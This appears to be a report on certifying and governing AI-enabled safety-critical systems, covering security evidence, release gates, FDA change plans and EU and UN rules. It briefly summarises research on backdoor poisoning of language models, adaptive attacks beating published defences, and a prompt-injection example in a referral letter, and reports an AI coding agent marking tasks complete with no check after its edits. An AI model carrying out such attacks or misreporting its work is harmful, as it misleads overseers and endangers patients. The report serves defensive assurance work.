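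The 2018 edition of Part 4-1 and the 2019 edition of Part 4-2 contain no requirements specific to learned components. Some general requirements still apply, including one for components to validate the syntax, length and content of their inputs. This stops a temperature reading of 9,000 degrees, but it may not stop an attacker who alters many readings slightly, keeping each within its normal range, so that a learned furnace controller chooses a dangerous setting. A conventional controller can be vulnerable to the same attack, but an engineer can usually calculate how it will respond to false readings. The developer of a learned controller has to find this out by testing, and needs a separate limit on the furnace's temperature in case the tests missed something.

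### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Many AI companies advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which applies to the organisation, not a product. The standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. Auditors check whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assesses AI risks and their effects on people, manages its data and suppliers, and corrects problems. The certificate has a stated scope, which may exclude some of the company's products. It is normally valid for three years, with yearly surveillance audits.

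Auditors may sample a particular model's records to check whether the company follows its own procedures, but they do not establish that the model is accurate or resists attack. The company can release new versions between audits without invalidating the certificate, provided it keeps the management system working. In a safety case, the certificate could support a claim that somebody reviews each release, but not a claim that the latest pedestrian detector is hard to fool. European standards bodies have drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish that a company meets that requirement either.

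### Evidence about the learned component

A developer who wants to argue that a learned component is secure has to add evidence that these certificates mostly leave out.

Some of the evidence used in security certification concerns provenance, meaning where the model and its data came from and whether anyone has altered them. A signed record can show that the deployed model is the one the laboratory tested, but not that its training data was harmless. An attacker may need to corrupt very little of that data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a hidden trigger in language models using about 250 poisoned documents. The number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones trained on far more data. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish,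 but a random check of the data would almost certainly have missed the poisoned documents. A developer therefore needs evidence about who could add to the training data as well as about its quality.

Resistance to manipulated inputs is harder to demonstrate. Testers define what the attacker may change, such as a small patch of an image, and then search for a change that makes the model fail. Finding one proves that the weakness exists, but if they find none, a better search might still succeed, so the measured attack success rate is only a lower limit. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models using attacks designed for each one. The original evaluations of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. An assessor should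 therefore ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked and had time to adapt, and give little weight to a score against a fixed list of old attacks.

Limits on access are the easiest to check because they don't depend on the model. Suppose someone hides an instruction in a referral letter, telling the software that drafts consultation notes to send the patient's record to an outside address. If the software can't reach outside addresses, the attack fails even if the model follows the instruction. FedRAMP's rule that users and devices get only the access they need already calls for similar evidence. But the software must read the record and write the note to be useful, so a hidden instruction could still make it leave out an allergy. The developer has to test for that separately.

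### Security evidence inside companies

Before the EUCC came into use, many makers of safety-critical products were only starting to organise their security evidence. In a 2024 study, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at six European companies, four in the car industry and two in medical technology. Companies in Europe and the United States often declined to take part because they planned to work on security evidence but had not yet started, so the six that agreed were probably ahead of most.

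The companies produced plenty of material, including penetration tests, code reviews, risk analyses and training records. They struggled to recognise which of it supported a security claim, and to manage it across the whole organisation. Four of the companies were still developing common processes and templates. At a truck maker, the teams working on cloud services and on in-vehicle electronics had different methods and levels of skill. One of its experts said, "The automotive industry as such is a bit immature when it comes to security".

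The truck maker's services were too interconnected to analyse individually, so its engineers reduced the work by defining a standard way to build and run a component. They analysed the risks of that pattern and applied the analysis wherever a team followed it. This approach would only partly work for learned components. Two detectors built the same way from different data can share an access-control analysis, but testing one against manipulated images provides little evidence about the other.

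The interviews are mainly useful as history, because the law now requires security evidence for many more products. UN Regulation No. 155, which requires carmakers to have a cybersecurity management system, has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024. The FDA issued final guidance in June 2025 on what makers of connected medical devices should submit. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will apply in full to most other connected products from December 2027. These rules give companies a reason to organise their evidence, but aren't proof that companies have done it well. In Wang and Groth's 2025 interviews, engineers still reported trouble connecting test results to the data behind a particular model.

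Mohamad and colleagues called the effect of AI on managing security evidence an open question. One effect that has since become clear is that AI helps people find flaws in products that have already passed their tests.

### When the outside world changes

By mid-November, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had entered the records for 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The total comes to about 300 a day, so a month-old scan could not have checked for some 9,000 of the latest entries. Most of these don't affect any given product, and attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities. But this share has stayed about the same while the total has doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. Many of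 the flaws were already there when the products passed their scans, which were accurate given what people knew at the time.

FedRAMP had to revise its evidence rules for a related reason. On 10 June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to prioritise vulnerabilities by how exposed and how easily exploitable they are. Six days later FedRAMP (2026) said the monthly scans that most Rev5 providers relied on were no longer sufficient, even for a provider that had followed the old rules and not changed its service. It brought forward the deadline for its new vulnerability rules from June 2027 to 7 December 2026, and said it would revoke the certification of any service not following them after 7 March 2027. Unless they have evidence to the contrary, providers must now assume that attackers can automate an exploit.

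The EUCC has a procedure for products that stay the same while the threats change. The laboratory that did the original evaluation reassesses the product, concentrating on its resistance to current attacks and reusing whatever results still apply. The certification body can then confirm the certificate, extend it, narrow its scope or withdraw it. Between reassessments, the vendor has to monitor reports of vulnerabilities and analyse any that might affect the product. If a vulnerability is exploitable and the vendor can't fix it, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

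This procedure may be put to use following an announcement on 5 December 2026. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer US post-quantum standards were unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

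Common Criteria does not cover the mathematical strength of cryptographic algorithms. A laboratory checks that a chip implements an accepted algorithm correctly and relies on cryptographers for the claim that the algorithm is hard to break. If one of the new weaknesses affects that algorithm, the chip's test results will still be accurate, but they will no longer show that the chip protects its data. The same could happen to a signature used to show where a model came from. Vendors can't yet tell whether their products are affected, because Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the algorithms. Vendors that built an affected algorithm into hardware may be unable to replace it.

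To deal with evidence that goes out of date, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors of the most capable general-purpose models state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that a finding lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. Much of the information needed to do this for cryptography already exists. Security targets normally name the algorithms a product uses, and ENISA now has to publish these targets, so it could search them for affected products once the weak algorithms are known. For a pedestrian detector, the developer would have to record which attacks the testers tried and how much the testers knew about the model, so that an assessor could tell when a new attack had made the result out of date.

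## Which rules must hold through every change?

A governance invariant is a rule that must hold for every version and release of a system. For example, a pedestrian detector's test images must never enter its training data, even if the developer replaces the network, the images and the code around them. Regulators rarely use the term, but their texts contain many such rules.

The term "invariant" comes from computer science, where it means a property that every step of a program preserves. If the property is true at the start, it is still true after a million steps. An assessor can reason about releases in the same way. Suppose a company retrains its detector every month. The accuracy figures in its safety case then go out of date every month, and no assessor can redo the whole evaluation that often. But the assessor can confirm that the release gate rejects any version whose test images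 overlap with its training images, and then check from time to time that the gate still works. A working gate prevents this overlap from inflating next month's accuracy figure, though it doesn't show that next month's detector will be good.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system that changes itself under six invariants, which stayed the same across every release. The list is short so that a person, and where possible a program, can tell whether a change preserves them. One invariant lets the system tighten its own policy but requires human approval to loosen it. This is a sensible default for permissions, but it works less well for a detector's confidence threshold. Raising the threshold risks missed pedestrians and lowering it risks ghost braking, so neither direction is simply stricter.

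### Eight rules and their sources

No single law contains all of the following rules, but each appears in at least one regulated sector.

| Rule | Failure it prevents | Example of a source | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The released version is the assessed version | The laboratory tests one detector and customers get another | UN Regulation No. 156, on vehicle software updates | Compare digital fingerprints of the two versions |
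| Every claim traces to current evidence | A test result outlives the version it describes | DO-178C, for aircraft software | Follow each claim to a result, then compare version numbers |
| Whoever builds does not alone judge | Developers overlook their own mistakes | DO-178C, for the most critical software | Compare the names on design and verification records |
| Test data stay separate from training data | A model scores well on examples it has memorised | Good Machine Learning Practice, principles that US, Canadian and British device regulators issued in 2021 | Search for duplicates; keep each patient or place in one set only |
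| A named person authorises release | A version goes out and nobody can say who decided | ISO 13485, for medical devices | Match every release to a signed approval |
| The system stays within its operating domain | The system runs in conditions nobody tested | UN Regulation No. 157, for automated lane keeping | Try to switch it on outside the domain; search the logs |
| Someone can stop the system or restore an earlier version | A faulty version keeps running | EU AI Act, Article 14 (stopping); UN Regulation No. 156 (failed updates) | Rehearse it |
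| Nobody can alter records unnoticed | A failed test becomes a pass | 21 CFR Part 11, the US rules on electronic records for drugs and medical devices | Alter a copy and see whether the software detects it |

### What counts as the same version?

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the number. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a certificate that binds the auditor's verdict to the fingerprints of the source code and of the settings used to build the program. A customer could then check that a product comes from the audited code without seeing the code. The proposal also makes the audit's settings public, because otherwise a developer could obtain a genuine certificate for a trivial test.

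The fingerprint of an AI-enabled system has to cover the source code, the trained weights, the confidence threshold, any written instructions to the model, and any documents the model looks things up in. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, describe a chatbot for regulated advice whose operator rebuilt its document collection every week. After three rebuilds in six weeks, the share of answers containing invented information had risen from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. The model had not changed, so a fingerprint of the model alone would not have changed either.

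Evidence also needs links to the versions it covers. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that, for the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires developers to trace each requirement to code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts against the applicant even if it works. Developers can't trace a learned component back to requirements this way, but they can still link each claim to a test result, and each result to the exact model and data used to produce it.

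Under DO-330, a related standard for the tools that engineers use in certification, a tool's earlier approval lapses when its working environment changes, unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. An applicant who forgets this analysis therefore has no evidence, which is safer than having stale evidence that still looks valid.

Software can only partly check that test data is separate from training data. A program can find identical images in both sets within minutes, but it may not detect that two different images show the same pedestrian a second apart, or that two hospitals scanned the same patient under different ID numbers. Someone who knows how the team collected the data has to decide whether to divide it by image, person or place.

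### Who may judge the work?

The rule that builders must not be the only judges of their own work is harder to apply when AI writes both the product and its tests. *Agile V* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes giving the jobs to separate AI agents. One writes the code, another writes the tests from the requirements without seeing the code, and a third runs the tests. A person approves the requirements at the start and the release at the end. Hiding the code from the agent that writes the tests prevents the tests from repeating a mistake in the code. For example, if the requirement says that a car should brake four seconds before a collision but the code says 14, tests based on the code might also expect 14.

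Koch and Wellbrock tried their method on a small test system for electronics, with about 500 lines of code. In the first round, the code passed the tests for every requirement. In the second, after a change request, the checking agent found ten problems, six of them major, including weak checks on inputs. The first round's tests had not covered input checks, so the perfect score was weak evidence that the code was sound. Using separate agents to build and test the code also doesn't help if the requirement itself is wrong. Since the trial used one commercial model in each round, both agents could have misread a requirement in the same way.

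Software can confirm that the developer and the reviewer are different employees, but not that the reviewer is independent in practice. For example, the reviewer may not feel free to delay a launch that their own manager has promised to customers.

### Limits, stops and records

A driverless taxi can easily stay within a geographic limit because it can track its position. A limit on driving in fog is harder to enforce, because the vehicle may need another learned component to estimate visibility. The limit then depends on the same kind of component it was meant to constrain, and the developer needs separate evidence that the new component works. A cruder rule, such as suspending the service whenever a weather station reports poor visibility, means fewer journeys but is much easier to check.

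Stopping also needs a plan, because a car that halts in a tunnel may be in more danger than one that drives on. The AI Act therefore refers to high-risk systems coming to a halt in a safe state. Returning to an earlier version is also risky if the update fixed a security flaw, because that restores the flaw. A team has to decide in advance which version it could safely return to, and practise going back to it.

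Testers can check some of these rules without knowing the system's internal design. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for giving AI agents access to tools, pairs its invariants with such checks. For example, after someone revokes an agent's access, every further request must fail with a fixed error code, and a tester can check this on each release.

Developers can protect records by storing each entry's fingerprint in the next entry, so that editing an old entry breaks every later link. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) built such a chain for the records of an AI coding agent. When they altered one of its 42,398 entries, the software detected the change, and checking the whole chain took about a third of a second. The original logs contained text resembling passwords or access keys in 1,326 places. The chain leaves out the content of messages and files so that it doesn't permanently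 store such text.

Someone who controls the whole file can rewrite such a chain from the beginning, so the company should regularly give the latest fingerprint to an outsider. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. *Hearsay* (2026) examined the records kept by popular frameworks for running AI agents and found that where these were incomplete, an auditor could reconstruct events only by trusting the software that wrote the records.

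### From written procedure to machine-checked policy

A company can start with a written procedure that requires, for instance, a test on night-time images before every release. People forget procedures, so the company may also have someone sign off that the test took place. It can go further and have the release software check the test result directly and block any version without one, which engineers call "policy as code".

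The difference between writing a rule and enforcing it is greatest when the rule is written for a model to follow. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026) studied language models that make financial decisions. Policies that existed only as text for the model to interpret failed under stress, while limits enforced by separate software held in all the conditions tested.

Automation also produces evidence sooner. According to *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026), evidence that teams compile by hand is often six months old when an auditor asks for it. The paper extends OSCAL, a format that security teams use to describe controls, so that software can record evidence while a model trains. A trial of this extension covered a credit-scoring model and a system for analysing medical images.

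Paul and Nandy turned the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk systems into 43 pass-or-fail criteria. Fifteen apply before deployment and cover data and risks, 14 apply at the release gate and cover robustness and bias, and 14 apply in operation and cover human oversight and logging.

Many of the Act's terms are vague, so the developer has to choose a number and record why. For "appropriate" robustness, the required pass rate is max(*f*, *b* − *d*), where *f* is a minimum for the field, *b* is the rate in the provider's documentation and *d* is a declared tolerance. With a minimum of 90%, a documented rate of 95% and a tolerance of two points, a new version must reach 93%. An assessor can see each figure and dispute it. The documented rate has to stay fixed for this limit to be an invariant. If the provider updates it after every release, the requirement can slip from 93% to 91% and then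 to 90% without any release breaking the rule.

Paul and Nandy tried the criteria on the advice chatbot and on a system that writes marketing copy. The automated checks found all eight problems that a manual audit had found in the chatbot, and all four in the other system. The chatbot audit took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of the 18 reviewing the failures. This is good evidence that software can take over much of the collecting, but weaker evidence that the criteria are complete, because the comparison cannot reveal problems that both audits missed and includes no count of false alarms.

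The framework leaves out questions such as whether a system is high-risk, and Paul and Nandy warn that a pass could inspire too much confidence. They also based the criteria on their own reading of the Act. No authority has yet enforced these duties, and ComplexDiscovery reported that the Council of the EU gave final approval to postponing them on 29 June 2026.

Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan (2026) propose a more general gate in *Audit-as-code*. It compares a bundle of evidence with a policy file and returns "pass", "warn" or "block". The gate scores how well an auditor could trace a decision back to the data and model, and how good the system's explanations are. Some failures, such as a serious leak of personal data or a gap of more than 0.10 between groups on a fairness measure, block a release whatever its scores.

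Of 1,000 synthetic cases, 409 passed the full gate, and missing evidence was the most common cause of failure. Muhammad and colleagues also tried a simpler gate that checked only whether the documents existed, and report that it let through about 41% of the cases with a serious safety failure. The full gate let none of these through, but it couldn't have, because the same rules defined both the gate and the right answer. The 41% figure is more informative, although it depends on how the researchers generated the cases.

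The framework also calculates a "readiness score", which helps decide how widely a system that passes may operate. The score is the square root of the system's risk multiplied by the lower of its two evidence scores, so it rises with risk, which looks backwards. If both evidence scores are 0.9, a system with a risk of 0.9 qualifies for deployment with audits, while one with a risk of 0.2 qualifies only for limited use. A program will apply a mistaken rule as consistently as a good one, so somebody independent has to review the policy file as well as the results. Changes to the file need the same review, since the easiest way to release a blocked version is to lower the threshold that blocked it.

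### One in four changes without a check

AI agents now write much of the code in ordinary products, and the Soei study shows how easily their work can go unchecked. Khan and Kumar K S, who work at Intel, analysed 45 sessions in which one of them had used an AI coding agent between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human instruction to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes, and an estimated 23.4% of these ended with no independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of the 322 tasks that the agent marked as complete after editing files, 186 had no check between the edit and the mark.

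"Verified" in this study means that a check ran, not that the code passed it, so the share of work with good evidence may be lower. It could also be higher, because the logs leave out any testing the developer did by hand outside the agent. The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a check. The first set of rules classed 42.1% of the episodes as unverified. This fell to 25.1% once the rules recognised activities such as opening the changed page in a browser, and a correction for remaining errors gave the final figure. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks.

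The study covers one developer and one agent product, and does not show that unchecked code reached customers, since a company would normally test again before release. It is most useful for showing how quickly evidence can go out of date. A test run at 10:00 is no evidence about an edit made at 10:05, even if the agent reports both in the same summary. Software can enforce this rule well by refusing to accept a change unless the tests have passed on exactly that version, but this check doesn't show whether the tests were any good.

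### When does a check become a formality?

A check becomes a formality when people can satisfy it without improving anything. Muhammad and colleagues applied their gate to five existing models. One, which detects abusive comments, failed because its fairness gap was 0.12, and the team adjusted its outputs until the gap was 0.08. Another, an image classifier, failed the version of the gate based on EU rules because it lacked a note to help people understand it. Adding one paragraph to its documentation was enough to fix this. The note might help a user, but a useless paragraph would also have passed.

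Software can reliably check identity and presence, such as whether two versions match, a signature exists, or a car left its permitted area. Deciding whether evidence supports its claim usually takes judgement. DO-178C makes this distinction explicitly, and Zietsman points out that it also applies to instructions for reviewers. The instruction "Review outputs before accepting them" includes no criteria for the review and no action to take if an output is bad.

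A company can test its gates by submitting something that should fail, such as a detector whose test set contains training images. Without such a test, the company can't tell whether a gate that has never blocked anything is broken or has only received good work.

### When approvals outgrow attention

Human approval is especially hard to assess from records, because a careful approval and a careless one leave the same signature. The problem grows as AI produces more work to approve. Bosch and colleagues mention that AI can generate code faster than people can review it. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), which analyses answers from 860 Microsoft developers, notes that reviewers face more code with less information about where it came from. The developers wanted AI tools to record the origin of their work, signal uncertainty, and have explicit limits on their authority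 and access.

In some systems, people cannot approve every action. Paul and Nandy give the example of an agent that looks up information, scores a risk and makes a recommendation in under two seconds. They suggest that a person approve irreversible actions in advance, review reversible ones of moderate risk within a deadline, and check only a sample of the rest. One of their criteria compares the length of the review queue with the reviewers' capacity.

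Sampling finds common faults and misses rare ones. The team reviewed 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 answers each day. If 5% of answers are bad, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one. If one answer in 1,000 is bad, the sample will include one only about every 20 days, while 12 bad answers go out daily. The reviewer also has to recognise the bad answer. If a rare error could seriously hurt someone, the developer needs a way to block it, because sampling will probably reveal it too late.

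Companies use sign-off partly to catch mistakes and partly to make someone answerable for the decision. A larger volume of work mainly interferes with catching mistakes. A clinical safety officer can take responsibility for a release without reading every line of code, if they can understand the main evidence and have the power to reject the release. It therefore makes sense to let software reject versions with missing tests or mismatched fingerprints, and to save the approver's time for failures the team wants to accept, changed thresholds, and odd results.

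Developers can also measure whether approvers are paying attention. Airport security systems insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. Similarly, a developer could occasionally submit a release candidate with a known serious fault, while making sure it can't reach customers. If approvers regularly sign off such versions, their signatures still show who was responsible for a release, but they are not evidence that it is safe.

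## Which changes need fresh approval?

If a change to an approved system is large enough, the company needs the regulator's approval before releasing the new version. Regulators therefore need a way to decide when a changed system is still the one they approved. Retraining makes this difficult. When a developer retrains a pedestrian detector on new images, nearly every number in the model changes, while the camera, the car and the task stay the same. The retrained detector has a new digital fingerprint but does the same job, so it could count as either a new product or the old one. Instead of deciding by fingerprint or job, regulators mostly ask whether the change could affect safety.

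Many other changes raise the same question. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists changes after which a claim that a robot is safe to use may no longer hold. They include a recalibrated sensor, a heavier payload, a change to a cloud service, a new group of users and the discovery of a new hazard, even when the robot itself is unchanged.

### Four ways to deal with change

A regulator can approve each significant change separately, which is the default for American medical devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so a maker that changes it generally has to make a new submission. The new version then gets an independent review, but even a fix for a known weakness has to wait for the decision.

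Alternatively, the regulator can approve a plan of future changes along with the original product, or approve the company's process for managing updates and let the company handle most of them. Under the UN's rules on vehicle software, regulators approve the company's process but also separately approve changes that affect an approved system.

The last option is to freeze the model. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI after it goes on sale, reports that makers generally lock their devices after authorisation. Freezing keeps the tested version in use, but its performance can still decline if, for example, a hospital buys new scanners or begins to treat older patients. *AEGIS* adds that FDA's adverse event database misses gradual decline because such decline isn't a reportable event.

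### Predetermined change control plans

In December 2022 Congress gave FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan with a device, so the maker can later carry out the changes in the plan without a new application. FDA set out its expectations for these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It replaced that guidance in August 2025 with a version that is still current, covers the main routes to market and keeps the same three parts.

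FDA's 2024 text illustrates them with invented products. One is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms.

- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change, the reason for it and how often to expect it. Here, the maker would retrain the model on more data from the same kinds of patient and the same signals.
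- The **modification protocol** sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It includes the acceptance limits. In this example, false alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity (the share of unstable patients the software detects) must stay within a stated margin of the original device's.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first alone and then in combination with the others.

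If a new version fails its limits, the maker does not release it and records the failure. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. An authorised plan is binding, although the guidance is not. A maker that departs from its plan will generally be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

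FDA also wants the maker to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Without the first comparison, a device could lose one percentage point of sensitivity every month, pass all twelve tests, and end the year twelve points below its original sensitivity. Crabtree and colleagues, drawing on interviews, also list the cumulative effect of frequent small modifications among the risks of regulating AI.

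### What a plan may not contain

Every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use. In general, it must also leave the indications for use alone, meaning the patients and conditions the device is for. FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Its examples show where the boundary lies:

| Device | Change that can go ahead under the example plan | Change that needs a new submission |
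|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Fewer false alarms after retraining | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera; a version for patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection of misplaced tubes | Detection of a collapsed lung |
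| Ventilator settings software | Retraining for one group of patients, tested as planned | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

The ventilator example is the strictest. The maker made the change it had planned, but it could not use the method it had promised for establishing the right answers, so it lost the exemption. This is reasonable, because a maker that could choose a new reference standard after seeing the data could choose one that its model happened to meet.

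FDA will consider plans in which software updates the model automatically, and suggests that makers define how far such updates can go. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan under the August 2025 guidance does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

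When FDA authorises a plan, it judges versions that do not yet exist. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) suggests that makers also state how often their training method produces a model that falls below a declared standard. This would help a reviewer, but a useful estimate takes many training runs. If a maker trains 20 models and all of them pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Neither FDA nor the EU's AI Act explicitly calls for this figure.

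### A lung scan model with acceptance limits

Fibresolve, from the American company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), a team that includes IMVARIA staff, describe the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*.

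Version 1 used only the scan. For version 2, the company trained a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combined its output with the first network's. If a patient's lung capacity is missing, the software uses version 1. The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. None of the patients were in the training data.

| Measure | Acceptance limit | Version 1 | Version 2 |
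|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of patients with the disease whom it identifies) | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity (share of other patients whom it correctly rules out) | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Change in sensitivity | Loss of less than 10 points | – | +3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1) |
| Change in specificity | Loss of less than 10 points | – | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

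Version 2 passed. It identified three more patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms than version 1. These differences could easily be chance, but the plan only required IMVARIA to show that the update had not made the device much worse. Whether a loss of almost ten points would be acceptable is a medical question, but IMVARIA based the margin on the statistical uncertainty in version 1's results. Version 1's sensitivity could have been as low as 31%. A smaller study would have had more uncertainty, so the same method would have allowed a larger loss.

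The test patients came from records collected between 2005 and 2018. Reusing them allows a fair comparison between versions, but it doesn't show how version 2 performs on today's patients and scanners. FDA therefore asks makers, in its guidance, to explain how newer data will supplement or replace the old. The results are also less certain for the 137 patients whose scans were of the quality the device is meant for. Specificity in this group was 84.5%, but the confidence interval extends down to 76%, so these patients alone would not have established that the device met the 80% minimum.

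### Few devices have a plan

Most makers of AI-enabled devices still don't use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 72% of those plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. An outsider therefore can't always tell what a maker has permission to change.

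*April 2026*, a monthly review by the consultancy Innolitics, counted three plans among 27 newly authorised devices and called this a slight uptick. This is weak evidence of growth, because if the true rate were still 5.4%, about one month in six would have three or more.

Dabek's team could not identify what holds makers back. One plausible reason is that a plan takes work up front and covers only changes the maker can foresee. A company that expects to replace its whole model in two years may prefer to wait and make one ordinary submission.

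The policy is still developing. FDA's broader guidance, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), would also cover devices without AI, but it remains a draft. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists finalising it among the agency's priorities for 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is also a priority for the fiscal year that began in October. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, has published its own guidance on change control plans for software, hoping to make national rules more alike.

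### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment each time it retrains the system by describing the retraining in the original technical documentation, much as with an American change plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description has to be. Nobody yet knows how much detail is enough, though "We will retrain the model periodically" is probably too vague.

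A customer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties. This could happen if a hospital buys such a system and fine-tunes it for a different purpose.

Medical devices have their own EU law with a different test. The maker of a higher-risk device needs approval from its notified body, the independent organisation that assessed the device, for changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes three ways of handling an updated model: within an agreed change procedure, through a renewed assessment, or by revising the technical documentation. It argues that recording only that a model "was updated" is inadequate, because the right treatment depends on what changed and for how long.

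The two tests can lead to different results. If a maker plans its retraining in advance, the retraining is not a substantial modification under the AI Act, but the notified body may still have to approve it under device law. In 2025 two EU advisory groups issued joint guidance on how the laws apply together. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) explains that the guidance lets a maker show compliance with both laws in a single assessment but leaves both sets of requirements in place.

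This may become simpler before the AI Act's high-risk rules reach medical devices in August 2028. The amendment that postponed those rules also allows the European Commission to limit the Act's requirements where device law gives equivalent protection, and the Commission has until August 2027 to specify how. A separate proposal from December 2025 would add predetermined change control plans to device law, but it was still under negotiation in August 2026. Freyer and colleagues welcome the plans, but object that they cover only changes a maker can anticipate. They would not cover changes in a diagnostic model that learns continuously from new cases, or in an agent that consults a constantly updated medical database.

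### Software updates on the road

UN Regulation No. 156, which has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024, concentrates on the manufacturer's process. An authority audits the company's software update management system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must identify the vehicles concerned, check that the software is compatible with them, and record whether it affects any approved system. An update to the music player would not affect one, so the manufacturer can release it without fresh approval.

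If an update affects an approved system, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority. A software identification number links the car's software to its approval, and the manufacturer must change the number whenever an update leads to an extended or new approval. An inspector can read the number from the car, but it does not show every small update made between approvals.

UN Regulation No. 185, the new rule for driverless vehicles, shares a procedure for changes with related UN regulations. The manufacturer tells the authority about a modification to the approved type. If the modification only alters details in the file and is unlikely to do appreciable harm, the authority revises the documents. If it requires further tests or inspections, the authority extends the approval. A large enough change requires a new approval.

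This procedure works better for a headlamp than for a driverless car whose manufacturer retrains its perception model every month. The car's approval depends on a safety case, so the authority has to consider which claims the new model might undermine, as well as which tests to repeat. A manufacturer might argue, as Waymo does in its own safety case, that its release process ensures that each version is safe enough. An authority that accepted this argument could let many updates through with little extra work, relying on its audits of the process and on in-service monitoring. No authority has had to decide whether to accept it, because the regulation is not yet in force.

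### Aircraft and models that learn in service

European and American aviation rules divide design changes into minor and major. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. In Europe, a company with an approved design organisation can approve its own minor changes, while the EU's aviation agency, EASA, approves most major ones. For the most significant changes, the applicant usually has to meet current safety rules for the affected parts, even if the aircraft is decades old.

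Whether retraining counts as a minor change depends on what the model does. If a camera system only helps the pilot find a taxiway, a small update might count as minor. If the system guides an automatic landing, the developer would struggle to show that retraining had no appreciable effect on reliability.

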